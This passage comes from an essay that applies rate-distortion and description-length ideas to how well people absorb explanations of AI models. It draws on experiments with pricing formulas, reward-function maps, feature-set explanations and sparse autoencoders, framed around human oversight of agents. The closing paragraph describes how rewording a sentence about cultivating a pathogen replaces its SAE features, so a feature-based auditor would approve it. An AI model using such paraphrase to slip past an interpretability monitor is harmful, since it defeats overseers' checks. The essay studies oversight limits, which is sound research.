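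Description length explains little of this delay. If length is the number of terms, defining "windy" takes three terms and each later use saves one, so the name shortens the rules only if it is used at least four times. Lage and colleagues used each named concept twice, which made the rules one term longer for a concept built from two conditions. They estimate that an extra term adds about two seconds. Most of the delay must come from something else, such as finding two lines and remembering the result of one while reading the other.

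The finding is consistent with Miller. CIA is a useful chunk because the reader learned it years ago, whereas "windy" meant "coughing or checking the news" for only one alien and one question. The volunteers were like Miller's beginners, who gained little from a recoding trick after studying it for a few minutes. Neither team tested whether a name starts to save time once people have used it for an hour.

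### Pricing flats with a visible formula

A rule about an alien cannot be wrong about the world, so the alien experiments could not show whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with real flats from the Upper West Side of New York. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, volunteers estimated sale prices with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two inputs:

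price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some volunteers saw the formula, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and for ordinary flats the two versions gave the same prediction after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

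The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice flats with their true prices, participants saw twelve new flats. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were traps. Flat 12, which the team invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. The model therefore adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms, which someone in a one-bedroom flat hardly needs.

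People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped because it was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions. On flat 12, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no formula. Flat 11, a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula priced it at $1,190,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction for this flat, but people without any model made better estimates than people who had one.

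These outcomes can be treated as three distortion functions for the same message. If the loss is a person's error in predicting the model's output, the two-input formula is the best of the four displays. If the loss is the distance between the person's own prediction and the model's, the formula makes no difference, and a person who copied the model blindly would score perfectly. If the loss is the failure to correct a large mistake by the model, the formula increases it.

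The results for the eight-input formula are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the first two experiments, people who saw it were worse at predicting the model than any other group, including people who saw no formula. The team had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. In the theory, the distortion-rate function D(R) cannot rise as R grows, because an ideal reader could ignore any surplus bits and do as well as before, but real readers don't know in advance which bits are surplus.

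The number of bits on the screen also seems too small to explain the trouble. A three-digit number has about 10 bits at most, so the eight coefficients and the adjustment come to 90 bits or fewer, and they were the same for every flat. Even by the low estimate, a person can use that many bits in 30 seconds. Applying the numbers is harder because it takes eight multiplications and a long sum, and mutual information does not measure that work.

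### Why the formula hid the mistake

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, to match typical American homes, and gave nearly the same results. In the third, with 1,000 people, the effect on mistakes disappeared. Volunteers in that experiment priced all twelve flats before they learned that a model existed, and they saw their own first estimates again when they revised them.

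Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of coefficients might distract people from the flat's odd layout. They also suggest that people may have anchored on their predictions of the model's price. Those who could see the formula correctly predicted the model's inflated price, which then pulled up their own estimates. Those who couldn't see it expected a sensible model to allow for the missing bedrooms, so they predicted a lower price and kept their own estimates low too.

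The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less. Half of the
participants also saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates whether or not people saw the formula, and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the formula distracted people, although the message also directed them to the two facts they needed to compare.

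The warning is close to optimal under the information bottleneck because it is very short and addresses what matters for the verdict. It worked because the experimenters already knew where the model failed. They could see at a glance from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The coefficients distracted volunteers pricing a flat, but they helped an analyst who was looking for weaknesses and had time to think. For everyday use, the team proposes adding a second model that flags unusual cases and hiding the formula until the user asks for it.

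These results warrant caution. They concern one model, one neighbourhood and a few unusual flats. The participants were members of the public who received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that even a couple of cents per correct answer changed how much information people used.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI system's help. One group saw no explanation, a second saw how much each input mattered, and two saw counterfactuals, which describe how the house would have to differ for the prediction to change. One of these two groups saw point counterfactuals, which give one value for each input, and the other saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range. Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group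 without explanations. The longer explanation did best, which counts against a simple rule that shorter is better. However, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

None of the explanations helped people predict the AI system's outputs on new houses, whereas the two-input formula had. An important difference is that Röber and colleagues took the explanations away before asking for predictions. People who had seen ranges chose to rely on the system more often. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a large mistake, because it had no equivalent of the flat with three bathrooms.

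The form of an explanation can matter even when its content is fixed. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as logical rules or as a logically equivalent score that adds up points. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by replacing its whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. The simpler look of whole-number points apparently made the model seem more trustworthy than it was.

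### Charts that trade detail against effort

In *COGAM* (short for Cognitive-GAM), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the effort of reading an explanation so that a designer could choose how much effort to require. They worked with generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict a price by adding up a separate curve for each input. The full explanation is a grid of line graphs. A sparse linear model is much simpler, with a single weight for each of the most important inputs, drawn as a bar. COGAM combines the two by keeping curves where they add most to accuracy, replacing others with bars and dropping the weakest inputs.

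Abdul and colleagues measured effort in visual chunks. A curve splits into a new chunk wherever it turns from rising to falling or back, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. To find out how much each kind of chunk adds to reading time, they timed 305 people studying and memorising different sets of charts. On a logarithmic scale of reading time, each section of a curve added 0.039, each bar 0.048 and each straight line on a graph of its own 0.071. A section of a curve added less than a whole straight line, probably because people take in several sections together.

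The fitted formula explained only about a third of the variation in reading time, even after accounting for the reader's age and recall. It can be used to rank two sets of charts by reading time, but not to predict how long a given overseer will need.

Abdul and colleagues then plotted effort against accuracy for many possible explanations of four data sets. In the Boston housing data, some mixed explanations were about as accurate as the full grid and took about as little effort as the bars. In another data set, every gain in accuracy required more effort. How much one can shorten an explanation without losing accuracy thus depends on what is being explained, just as the curve in rate-distortion theory depends on the source.

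A test with just under 400 people used one of the trade-offs from the Boston data. People read the mixed charts as quickly as the bars and remembered them just as well, but were slower and less accurate with the full grid. When the charts came back on screen and people had to say how a change in one input would alter the price, however, they made the smallest errors with the full grid, larger ones with the mixed charts and the largest with the bars. Readers have to multiply to get the answer from a bar, but can read it directly off a curve.

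So the best length depended on whether people could look at the explanation while answering. An overseer who must remember an explanation after reading it once needs a shorter version than one who can keep it open and search it. The chart-reading test at the beginning also excluded most of the public, as only about one in five of the 1,858 people who started passed it.

### Where a curve in bits is still missing

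The COGAM plots look like rate-distortion curves, with effort in place of rate, but they show the accuracy of the simplified model before anyone reads it. Information can be lost when the designer simplifies the model and again when the reader fails to use what is left. The flat-price experiments held the first loss nearly constant and measured the second.

Recent work has plotted more curves for the first loss. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), medical checklists became more accurate as rules were added, though on many tasks the gains were small after four or five. The six-rule maximum came from an assumption about what clinicians can remember at the bedside, not from a measurement. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) comes closer to including the reader. It plots the predictive accuracy lost by simplifying an equation for loans or fraud against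 the gain in how easy people found it. But people answered 92 to 100% of the comprehension questions correctly with every version, so the plot compares accuracy with perceived ease. Preferences also varied by profession, with finance and risk staff mostly preferring a rule that gave directions of effect and AI researchers preferring points.

For the second loss, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to predict a classifier's decisions from heatmaps that marked the important part of a signal. The researchers deliberately shifted the marks away from the right place. Even fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee good predictions. A moderate shift reduced accuracy, and further shifts changed little. If that pattern is typical, a slightly wrong explanation may be nearly as bad as a very wrong one, whereas the theory's curves are smooth.

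These experiments measured explanation length in lines, terms, inputs or visual chunks, whereas later work on reward functions counts bits. Those units are only proxies for description length, and a line of rules cannot be compared with a section of a curve. Response time is a poor proxy for absorbed information, since a slow reader may be confused or careful. The data needed to estimate decision information often exist. For example, the code and data for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) are public, so a researcher could estimate how much participants' price predictions depended on the true prices in each group.

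Published percentages sometimes allow a rough estimate of how much information people's verdicts carry. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, while seeing its two best answers. The model was right on 46 of them. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If adopting counts as approval, and people saw each question equally often, each verdict carried about 0.02 bits about whether the model was right, out of a possible 0.96. The estimate is slightly unfair to them, because some who adopted a suggestion on the model's wrong answers still got the question right, presumably by picking its second choice. Even so, they could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

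## Explaining a reward function at different levels of detail

Bits can serve as a common unit for measuring both lines of rules and sections of a curve. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) calculated how many bits each explanation in a series carried and how much error it left, then tested the explanations on people.

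The explanations described reward functions. A reward function gives an AI agent a number for each situation it can reach, and in reinforcement learning the agent learns to act so that these numbers add up to as much as possible. It often takes the form of a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = ω₁φ₁(s) + ω₂φ₂(s) + …

For the agent on the file server, one feature might be gigabytes freed, with a weight of +1, and another might be deleted files that somebody still needed, with a weight of −50. Before the agent deleted anything, an engineer who saw these weights could object that −50 was too mild. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a related use. When an agent is trying to infer what people want, they can teach it faster if they can see where its current guess is wrong.

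Sanneman and Shah had already compared many ways of presenting a reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Showing people the reward directly worked well, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Hand-made groupings of similar features supported understanding better than every other method except direct information, and in complex settings they were also associated with a lower workload. The 2023 experiments replaced these with groupings that an algorithm produced.

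### From squares to regions

In the first experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and +1, and the task was to find a good route across. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions and showed a single value for each. To draw the regions, Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck in this form:

maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

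X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is the region it belongs to. A larger β penalizes detail more heavily and so gives a coarser map, whereas in the formula from Tishby and colleagues a larger β gives a finer one.

The second term is the complexity of the map, or the number of bits that the region carries about the square. In general it is the average, over squares, of how far the probabilities of the regions shift once one knows the square:

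I(X; Z) = Σ p(x) D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If every square is equally likely and belongs to exactly one region, the formula reduces to the entropy of the region. For N squares, with n_k of them in region k, that is

I(X; Z) = −Σ (n_k/N) log₂(n_k/N)

The distortion is the mean squared error of somebody who guesses each square's reward from its region alone:

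D = (1/N) Σ (y − ŷ(z))²

The best guess ŷ(z) is the average reward in the region.

### A grid worked by hand

One of the two grids, the "Manhattan grid", has a reward of +1 at a single square. The reward falls by about a third with each step away from it, counting only horizontal and vertical moves. With the best square in the second column and fourth row, the rewards are:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
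|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Row 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Row 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A map with one region carries no bits. The reader's best guess for every square is the overall average, 0.07, and the mean squared error is 0.231.

For two regions, the split with the least squared error puts the 11 squares with a positive reward in the first region and the other 14 in the second. The complexity is (11/25) × log₂(25/11) + (14/25) × log₂(25/14) = 0.52 + 0.47 = 0.99 bits. The average rewards in the two regions are 0.52 and −0.29. The squared errors around those averages sum to 0.53 in the first region and 1.30 in the second, and dividing the total by 25 gives a distortion of 0.073.

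The best four-region map splits each of these in two. Its regions are the five squares worth at least 0.67, the six worth 0.33, the eleven worth 0 or −0.33, and the three worst squares. The complexity rises to 1.85 bits and the distortion falls to 0.019. A map with one region for each of the seven reward levels takes 2.54 bits and leaves no error. The first bit removes about two-thirds of the error, and the next 0.86 bits remove three-quarters of what is left. These reductions are close to the rule from Cover and Thomas that each bit cuts the squared error of a normally distributed quantity to a quarter.

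The grid also shows why Sanneman and colleagues measured squared error as well as bits. Merging the four squares worth 0.67 with the six worth 0.33 loses the same number of bits about the reward as merging those four with the six worth 0, but the second merger adds four times as much squared error.

Along the best curve, more bits always come with less distortion, so an experiment that used only the best maps could not separate the effects of the two. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also ran the bottleneck on the wrong target, preserving a square's column or row number instead of its reward, which produced vertical or horizontal strips. In the hand-worked grid, a map that separates the three left columns from the two right ones has almost the same complexity as the best two-region map but nearly twice the distortion.

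| Map | Regions | Bits per square | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 0 | 0.231 |
| By reward | 2 | 0.99 | 0.073 |
| By reward | 4 | 1.85 | 0.019 |
| By reward, exact | 7 | 2.54 | 0 |
| By column | 2 | 0.97 | 0.141 |
| By column | 5 | 2.32 | 0.116 |

Even when shown all five columns separately, the reader makes larger errors than with the two-region map, which takes less than half as many bits. An engineer who asks an agent for more detail can get a longer account that is worse for the purpose, if the extra detail concerns the wrong thing.

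### Two grids and two colour charts

The second grid's rewards were drawn at random, so the rewards of neighbouring squares were unrelated. The other experiment used 122 colours instead of squares. In one version, the reward was the amount of blue, from 0 to 1. In the other, the blue scale was divided into eight bands with scrambled rewards, so two almost identical shades could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. The wrong target in this experiment was the amount of red. When the chart was split into two groups by redness, their average blue values were 0.43 and 0.47, so the reader learned almost nothing from the split.

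Each participant saw one of 15 maps for the smooth reward function and one of 15 for the irregular one, then answered three sets of questions.

The first, feature ranking, asked people to rank the squares or colours by importance, with ties allowed. The score compares the set of pairwise orderings in the person's answer, W_H, with the true set, W_GT:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

For the second, best demonstration, people marked the route they thought would earn the most. Its score sets the reward R(ξᴴ) of their route against the best and worst possible routes, ξ* and ξ⁻:

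BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

Finally, people rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a 1988 questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each of the six questions had 21 possible answers.

Fifty-one people took the grid survey and 47 took the colour survey. Sanneman and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete, which left 45 in each. They report Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises, regardless of how much each changes.

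| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, scrambled | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The correlations without a note were all significant at p < 0.001. Workload rose significantly with complexity in only one of the four cases. The colour results are a little weaker than they appear, because a two-tailed test with 45 people would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24. The 0.13 in the first row matches a two-tailed test. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled each person's two answers and allowed for some people generally reporting a higher workload than others, complexity had a significant effect on workload in both experiments.

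### What the understanding scores measured

A correlation of −0.97 is very high for an experiment on people, probably because the map stayed on the screen while participants ranked the squares. Someone who copied the values from the map into the answer boxes would get a score that depended only on the map. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in another kind of test, where the explanation often contains the answer and leaves the user nothing to work out. Copying would also explain why the colour correlations were lower, since people had to match shades between two charts, which left more room for mistakes.

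The high correlations show that people with better maps did better, but the average person with a very good map was still far from the true ranking on the feature-ranking measure. The line fitted to the pooled grid data gives a score of only 0.35 at zero distortion, where perfectly copying the exact map would earn 1.

Best demonstration is closer to what an overseer does because it requires a decision, but it is a much less sensitive test, as the hand-worked grid shows. Suppose the route goes from the top left corner to the bottom right in the fewest possible steps, passing through nine squares. The best route earns 2.33 and the worst −3.67. A person who has only the two-region map, and passes through as many of the better squares as possible, earns either 1.67 or 2.33, for a score of at least 0.89. But a person who picks one of the 70 shortest routes at random scores 0.71 on average, so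 even a perfect map, which would give a score of 1, can add only 0.29 to that average.

Sanneman and colleagues give this as one reason why best demonstration failed in the colour experiment, where some people with useless maps guessed the best route. They also point to the display. The grid maps lay over the same squares people had to cross, but the colour maps lay over a chart, so people had to carry each value from the chart to a separate route grid. That step can stop people from using the information in the explanation, even though it adds no bits.

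The two-region map leaves nearly a third of the original squared error, but a traveller who uses it to choose a route falls short of the best route by at most a ninth of the range between the best and worst routes. The number of bits a reader needs therefore depends on whether they have to predict rewards or choose a route.

### Workload as a stand-in for rate

Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer decide how much workload is acceptable, find the complexity that produces it, and choose the map with the least distortion at that complexity. This procedure needs a steep and reliable relationship between complexity and workload, but the relationship in the data is loose.

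In the pooled grid data, workload started at about 80 points for a map with no information and rose by 33.5 points per bit. In the colour data, it started at 156 points and rose by 39 per bit. If both surveys totalled answers the same way, changing the task raised workload by more than two extra bits did in the grid experiment, although the participants also differed. Improving the display might therefore reduce an overseer's workload more than cutting the explanation would.

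The formula for complexity also ignores layout. A four-region map has 1.85 bits whether its regions are compact or scattered, as long as their sizes are the same. Scattered regions are surely harder to read, which may be why complexity raised workload more clearly in the random grid than in the Manhattan grid, where the best maps consist of compact rings. The experiment does not show that people respond to the bits themselves, since the number of regions rose along with the bits and could explain the results equally well.

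An experiment with logical explanations separates bits from effort more clearly. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then tested them on new ones without explanations. They simplified some explanations by clustering, such as replacing "lives in water" and "lives in mud" with "lives in water or mud", and others by removing details that did not affect the classification. Clustering made people more accurate, and removal made them faster.

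The paper illustrates removal with flowers that all have spiky leaves, so the explanation need not mention the leaves. A feature that never varies has zero entropy, and deleting it leaves the complexity unchanged. If that example is typical of the material, people saved time by skipping words that carried no information, and description length would have predicted this saving better than mutual information would.

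More information can even make a task feel easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people working with an algorithm that searches for good settings by trial and error reported lower mental demand and effort when they received explanations. With visual explanations, average effort fell from 66.7 to 57.0 on a 100-point scale. Sanneman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explaining an AI system lowered workload, raised it, or made little difference. An explanation takes effort to read but can save the effort of working something out, and a questionnaire given after the task measures only the net effect.

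The questionnaire itself has problems. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical and methodological issues with measuring workload this way. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats a warning that the combined score can hide where the load comes from, since a slow website and a difficult map could produce the same total. The performance question runs in the opposite direction from the others, and Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that this confuses people and leads to wrong answers. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the scale only 38% on a checklist of good practice in questionnaire design.

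Other researchers are trying to predict workload before anyone does the task. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) does this with simulated agents. It varies the difficulty of office tasks by adding acts and pieces of information, making the steps depend on one another, and changing the situation as the task proceeds. The bits in a reward map correspond roughly to the first kind of difficulty. An engineer supervising an agent also faces the other two, because they have to follow a chain of dependent steps on a server that keeps changing.

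### How far the grids are from oversight

The explanations were small enough that nobody should have run out of capacity. Complexity is given in bits per square, so the exact map of the Manhattan grid takes 25 × 2.54, or about 63 bits, plus the values of its seven regions. That is below even the rough 30-second budget of 100 to 300 bits. Participants had no time limit and took 19.5 minutes on average over the whole survey. The best performers also received a $20 bonus, which gave participants a good reason to take care. The experiment can therefore show effort rising with detail, but not the point at which a reader gives up or starts to miss things.

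Participants also did not have to judge whether the reward function was a good one. Their task was to learn it, and a person with a misleading map could not tell that it was misleading. An overseer has to compare the agent's reward function with what people want and object if the two differ, and none of the three measures covers that.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) comes closer, with a user study in which people had to pick the reward function that would lead an agent to behave better. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than chance, although three people made no mistakes. Most people chose better when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with human preferences about the agent's behaviour. Like the red warning about the flat with three bathrooms, the score depends on what somebody already knows, here what good behaviour looks like.

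Sanneman and colleagues also note that their algorithm needs the true reward function to draw the map, and that the distortion would be higher without it. They had the true function for the grid because they wrote the rewards themselves. The reward function for a large language model is usually another neural network, which has no list of squares to colour in, and the trained model may have learned to pursue something slightly different from what that network rewards. The exact bottleneck method also slows down considerably as the number of squares grows, although approximate versions exist.

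Somebody also has to choose the level of detail. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users can do this themselves. The team trained image-recognition networks that sort clothes into anything from a few broad categories to many narrow ones. When a network then had to learn to separate tops, shoes and everything else from one example of each, a medium level of detail worked best, with about 70% accuracy. One example was too little to learn from when the categories were very fine, and the network could not tell the groups apart when they were very coarse. With 50 examples of each, the most detailed network did almost as well as the best.

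Peng and colleagues then asked 80 people, in four groups of 20, to choose the best of four versions of a network for the three-way sorting task. Of those who saw pictures of the categories formed by the team's new type of network, 55% chose correctly. Of those who saw only a graph of the same network's error, 10% did, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Many people who saw a graph chose the version with the lowest error, which kept more detail than the task needed.

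## How long a faithful explanation of a neural network must be

A trained neural network has no list of rewards to map, so it is an open question how long an explanation must be to faithfully describe what the network computes. Researchers have measured that length in input features, bits and proof steps. The experiments below measured only networks, so they show how much there is to explain but not how much of it a person would absorb.

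### The fewest inputs that fix the output

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, explain one decision at a time. A classifier Φ gives an input x a score between 0 and 1. The explanation is a set S of the input's features, such as some of the pixels in an image. To test S, one keeps those features and fills in all the others at random, which produces an altered input y. The distortion is half the average squared change in the score:

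D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

The rate-distortion function is then the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min |S|, over all sets S with D(S) ≤ ε

The method is called Rate-Distortion Explanation, or RDE. Suppose a monitor on the file server reads ten yes-or-no facts about each deletion. It scores the deletion 1, for "dangerous", if the file is in the production folder and has no backup, and 0 otherwise. For a dangerous deletion, if every fact is filled in at random, the score stays at 1 a quarter of the time and the distortion is 0.375. Holding only the folder fact fixed reduces the distortion to 0.25, and holding both the folder and backup facts fixed reduces it to zero, so R(0) = 2. A deletion outside the production folder needs only one fact, because the folder alone determines the score.

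"Rate" here means a number of features, whereas Shannon's rate is a number of bits. Counting features leaves out the bits needed to say which ones they are. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and naming a particular set of 50 takes about 264 bits, before giving their brightness. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to networks that process graphs and measured size in bits, by scaling the features' weights to sum to one and taking the entropy. For 50 equally weighted pixels this gives only 5.6 bits, which is the number needed to identify one of the 50 to somebody who already knows the set.

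The distortion also compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, not with the correct answer. An explanation of a wrong decision can therefore have zero distortion, and the overseer must still work out that the decision is wrong.

Finding the smallest set is extremely hard. With d features there are 2^d possible sets, and checking one means working out what share of all the random fill-ins would preserve the output. Macdonald and colleagues report that the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists assume to be much harder than NP. Even finding a set close to the smallest is hard. Listing all d features gives a set at most d times too large. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. Since α can be close to 0, this rules out even guarantees only slightly better than the one from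 listing everything.

The proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Macdonald and colleagues build a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every switch in a long row is on. In the input to be explained, all the formula's variables and all the switches are on. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing a fairly small set of inputs will almost always keep the output at 1. If none does, keeping it at 1 requires fixing nearly the whole row of switches. A good approximation algorithm could tell these two cases apart and so solve the original problem. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to explain.

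Macdonald and colleagues gave every pixel a relevance between 0 and 1, choosing the values to balance low distortion against low total relevance. They then started with images of random pixels and restored the original pixels, most relevant first. On handwritten digits, distortion fell faster with their method, RDE, than with any of seven established methods. On photographs, distortion also fell fastest with RDE at first, but RDE no longer had the lowest distortion once many pixels were restored.

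Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that random filling can produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the explanation may reflect how the network responds to unrealistic images. They suggest using a second network to fill in plausible content. They also allow explanations made of wavelets or sound frequencies instead of pixels, so the length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary, much as Grünwald warned about codes.

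Later work has confirmed how hard the search is and found some ways around it. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extended the hardness results to continuous inputs. They also trained networks to output a short sufficient set of features with each prediction, with little loss of accuracy. This avoids the search but requires training a new network, so it does not explain an existing one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that a fast algorithm can come within a constant factor of the smallest set of features that suffices on average across a data set. No such guarantee is possible for a single decision, which is what an overseer approving one action needs explained. They also cite earlier studies in which sufficient features helped people predict a model better than importance scores did. Researchers have therefore tested this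 form of explanation on people, but not the theory about its length.

### Counting the bits in a network's features

A set of pixels shows which inputs mattered, but not what the network did with them. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a small GPT-2 model, an early language model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers, and most of them mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form:

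h ≈ Dz, where z = σ(Wh + b) and most entries of z are zero

Here h is the list of activations, and each column of D is a dictionary entry called a feature. The vector z gives the strength of each feature, W and b are learned numbers, and σ is a simple function that sets many of the strengths to zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the SAE as a two-part code for sending activations to a friend. The friend needs the dictionary once, and then, for every token, a list of the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of N, and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

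L₀ × (B + log₂ N) bits

One study compares a typical SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes. The first sends the raw activations. The second has a separate dictionary entry for every possible 128-token text, so a single feature is always enough.

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 features, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

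Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. With the correction, the SAE's message is still the shortest, but by 30% rather than a factor of ten. The comparison also overstates the SAE's advantage, as they acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

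A better reason to reject the last code is the size of its dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits. Compared with sending raw activations, the SAE saves that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would have more than 10^600 entries, too many for the savings ever to offset.

Counting bits changes which dictionary size looks best. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature, because there are twice as many features to choose from. Going from 25,000 features to 50,000 raises the number of bits needed to describe each active feature from 21.6 to 22.6, so the message gets shorter only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. A researcher who minimised only the number of active features would accept a larger dictionary for any reduction, and would end up with ever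 larger dictionaries.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training SAEs of different sizes to the same squared error. Features in the largest dictionaries looked like whole digits from the training data, and those in the smallest looked like dots or blurs. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

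The same accounting shows when a combination of two features should get its own feature. Suppose one feature marks a delete command and another marks the production database, and each is active 10% of the time. An SAE could add a third feature for when both apply and keep the first two for when only one does. This always lowers the average number of active features. But if the two are independent, they coincide 1% of the time, and the third feature raises the description length from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If they coincide 8% of the time, it lowers the length to 0.685 bits. The principle therefore favours adding features for common combinations, whereas an overseer might most want one for a rare combination.

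Even the best of these descriptions is far too long to read. The SAE's 1,405 bits cover one token at one layer, whereas a person can use perhaps 100 to 300 bits in 30 seconds. That count also excludes the dictionary, so the reader would already have to know what 25,000 features stand for. In the alien experiments, a single unfamiliar concept slowed people down by several seconds.

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition for readability, which they call independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings. Without this condition, the reader might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features. They propose description length as a cheaper substitute for human ratings of how understandable an SAE is, but they did not collect ratings to check whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand.

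Choosing a dictionary by its description length is not standard practice. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the network's layer and chose 16 based on reconstruction error, how interpretable the features looked and the share of features that never became active. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) comes closer to using description length. Its training penalty favors using fewer dictionary entries, which shortened the description of small photographs.

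Two problems raise doubts about what an SAE's bits describe. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAEs are unstable from one training run to the next, so an overseer who has learned one dictionary may have to learn another after retraining. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that slightly rewording a sentence can replace many of its most active features. In their example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features for that meaning, but after a synonym swap its main features concern workplace culture. An auditor who read only the features would block the original sentence and approve the reworded one.

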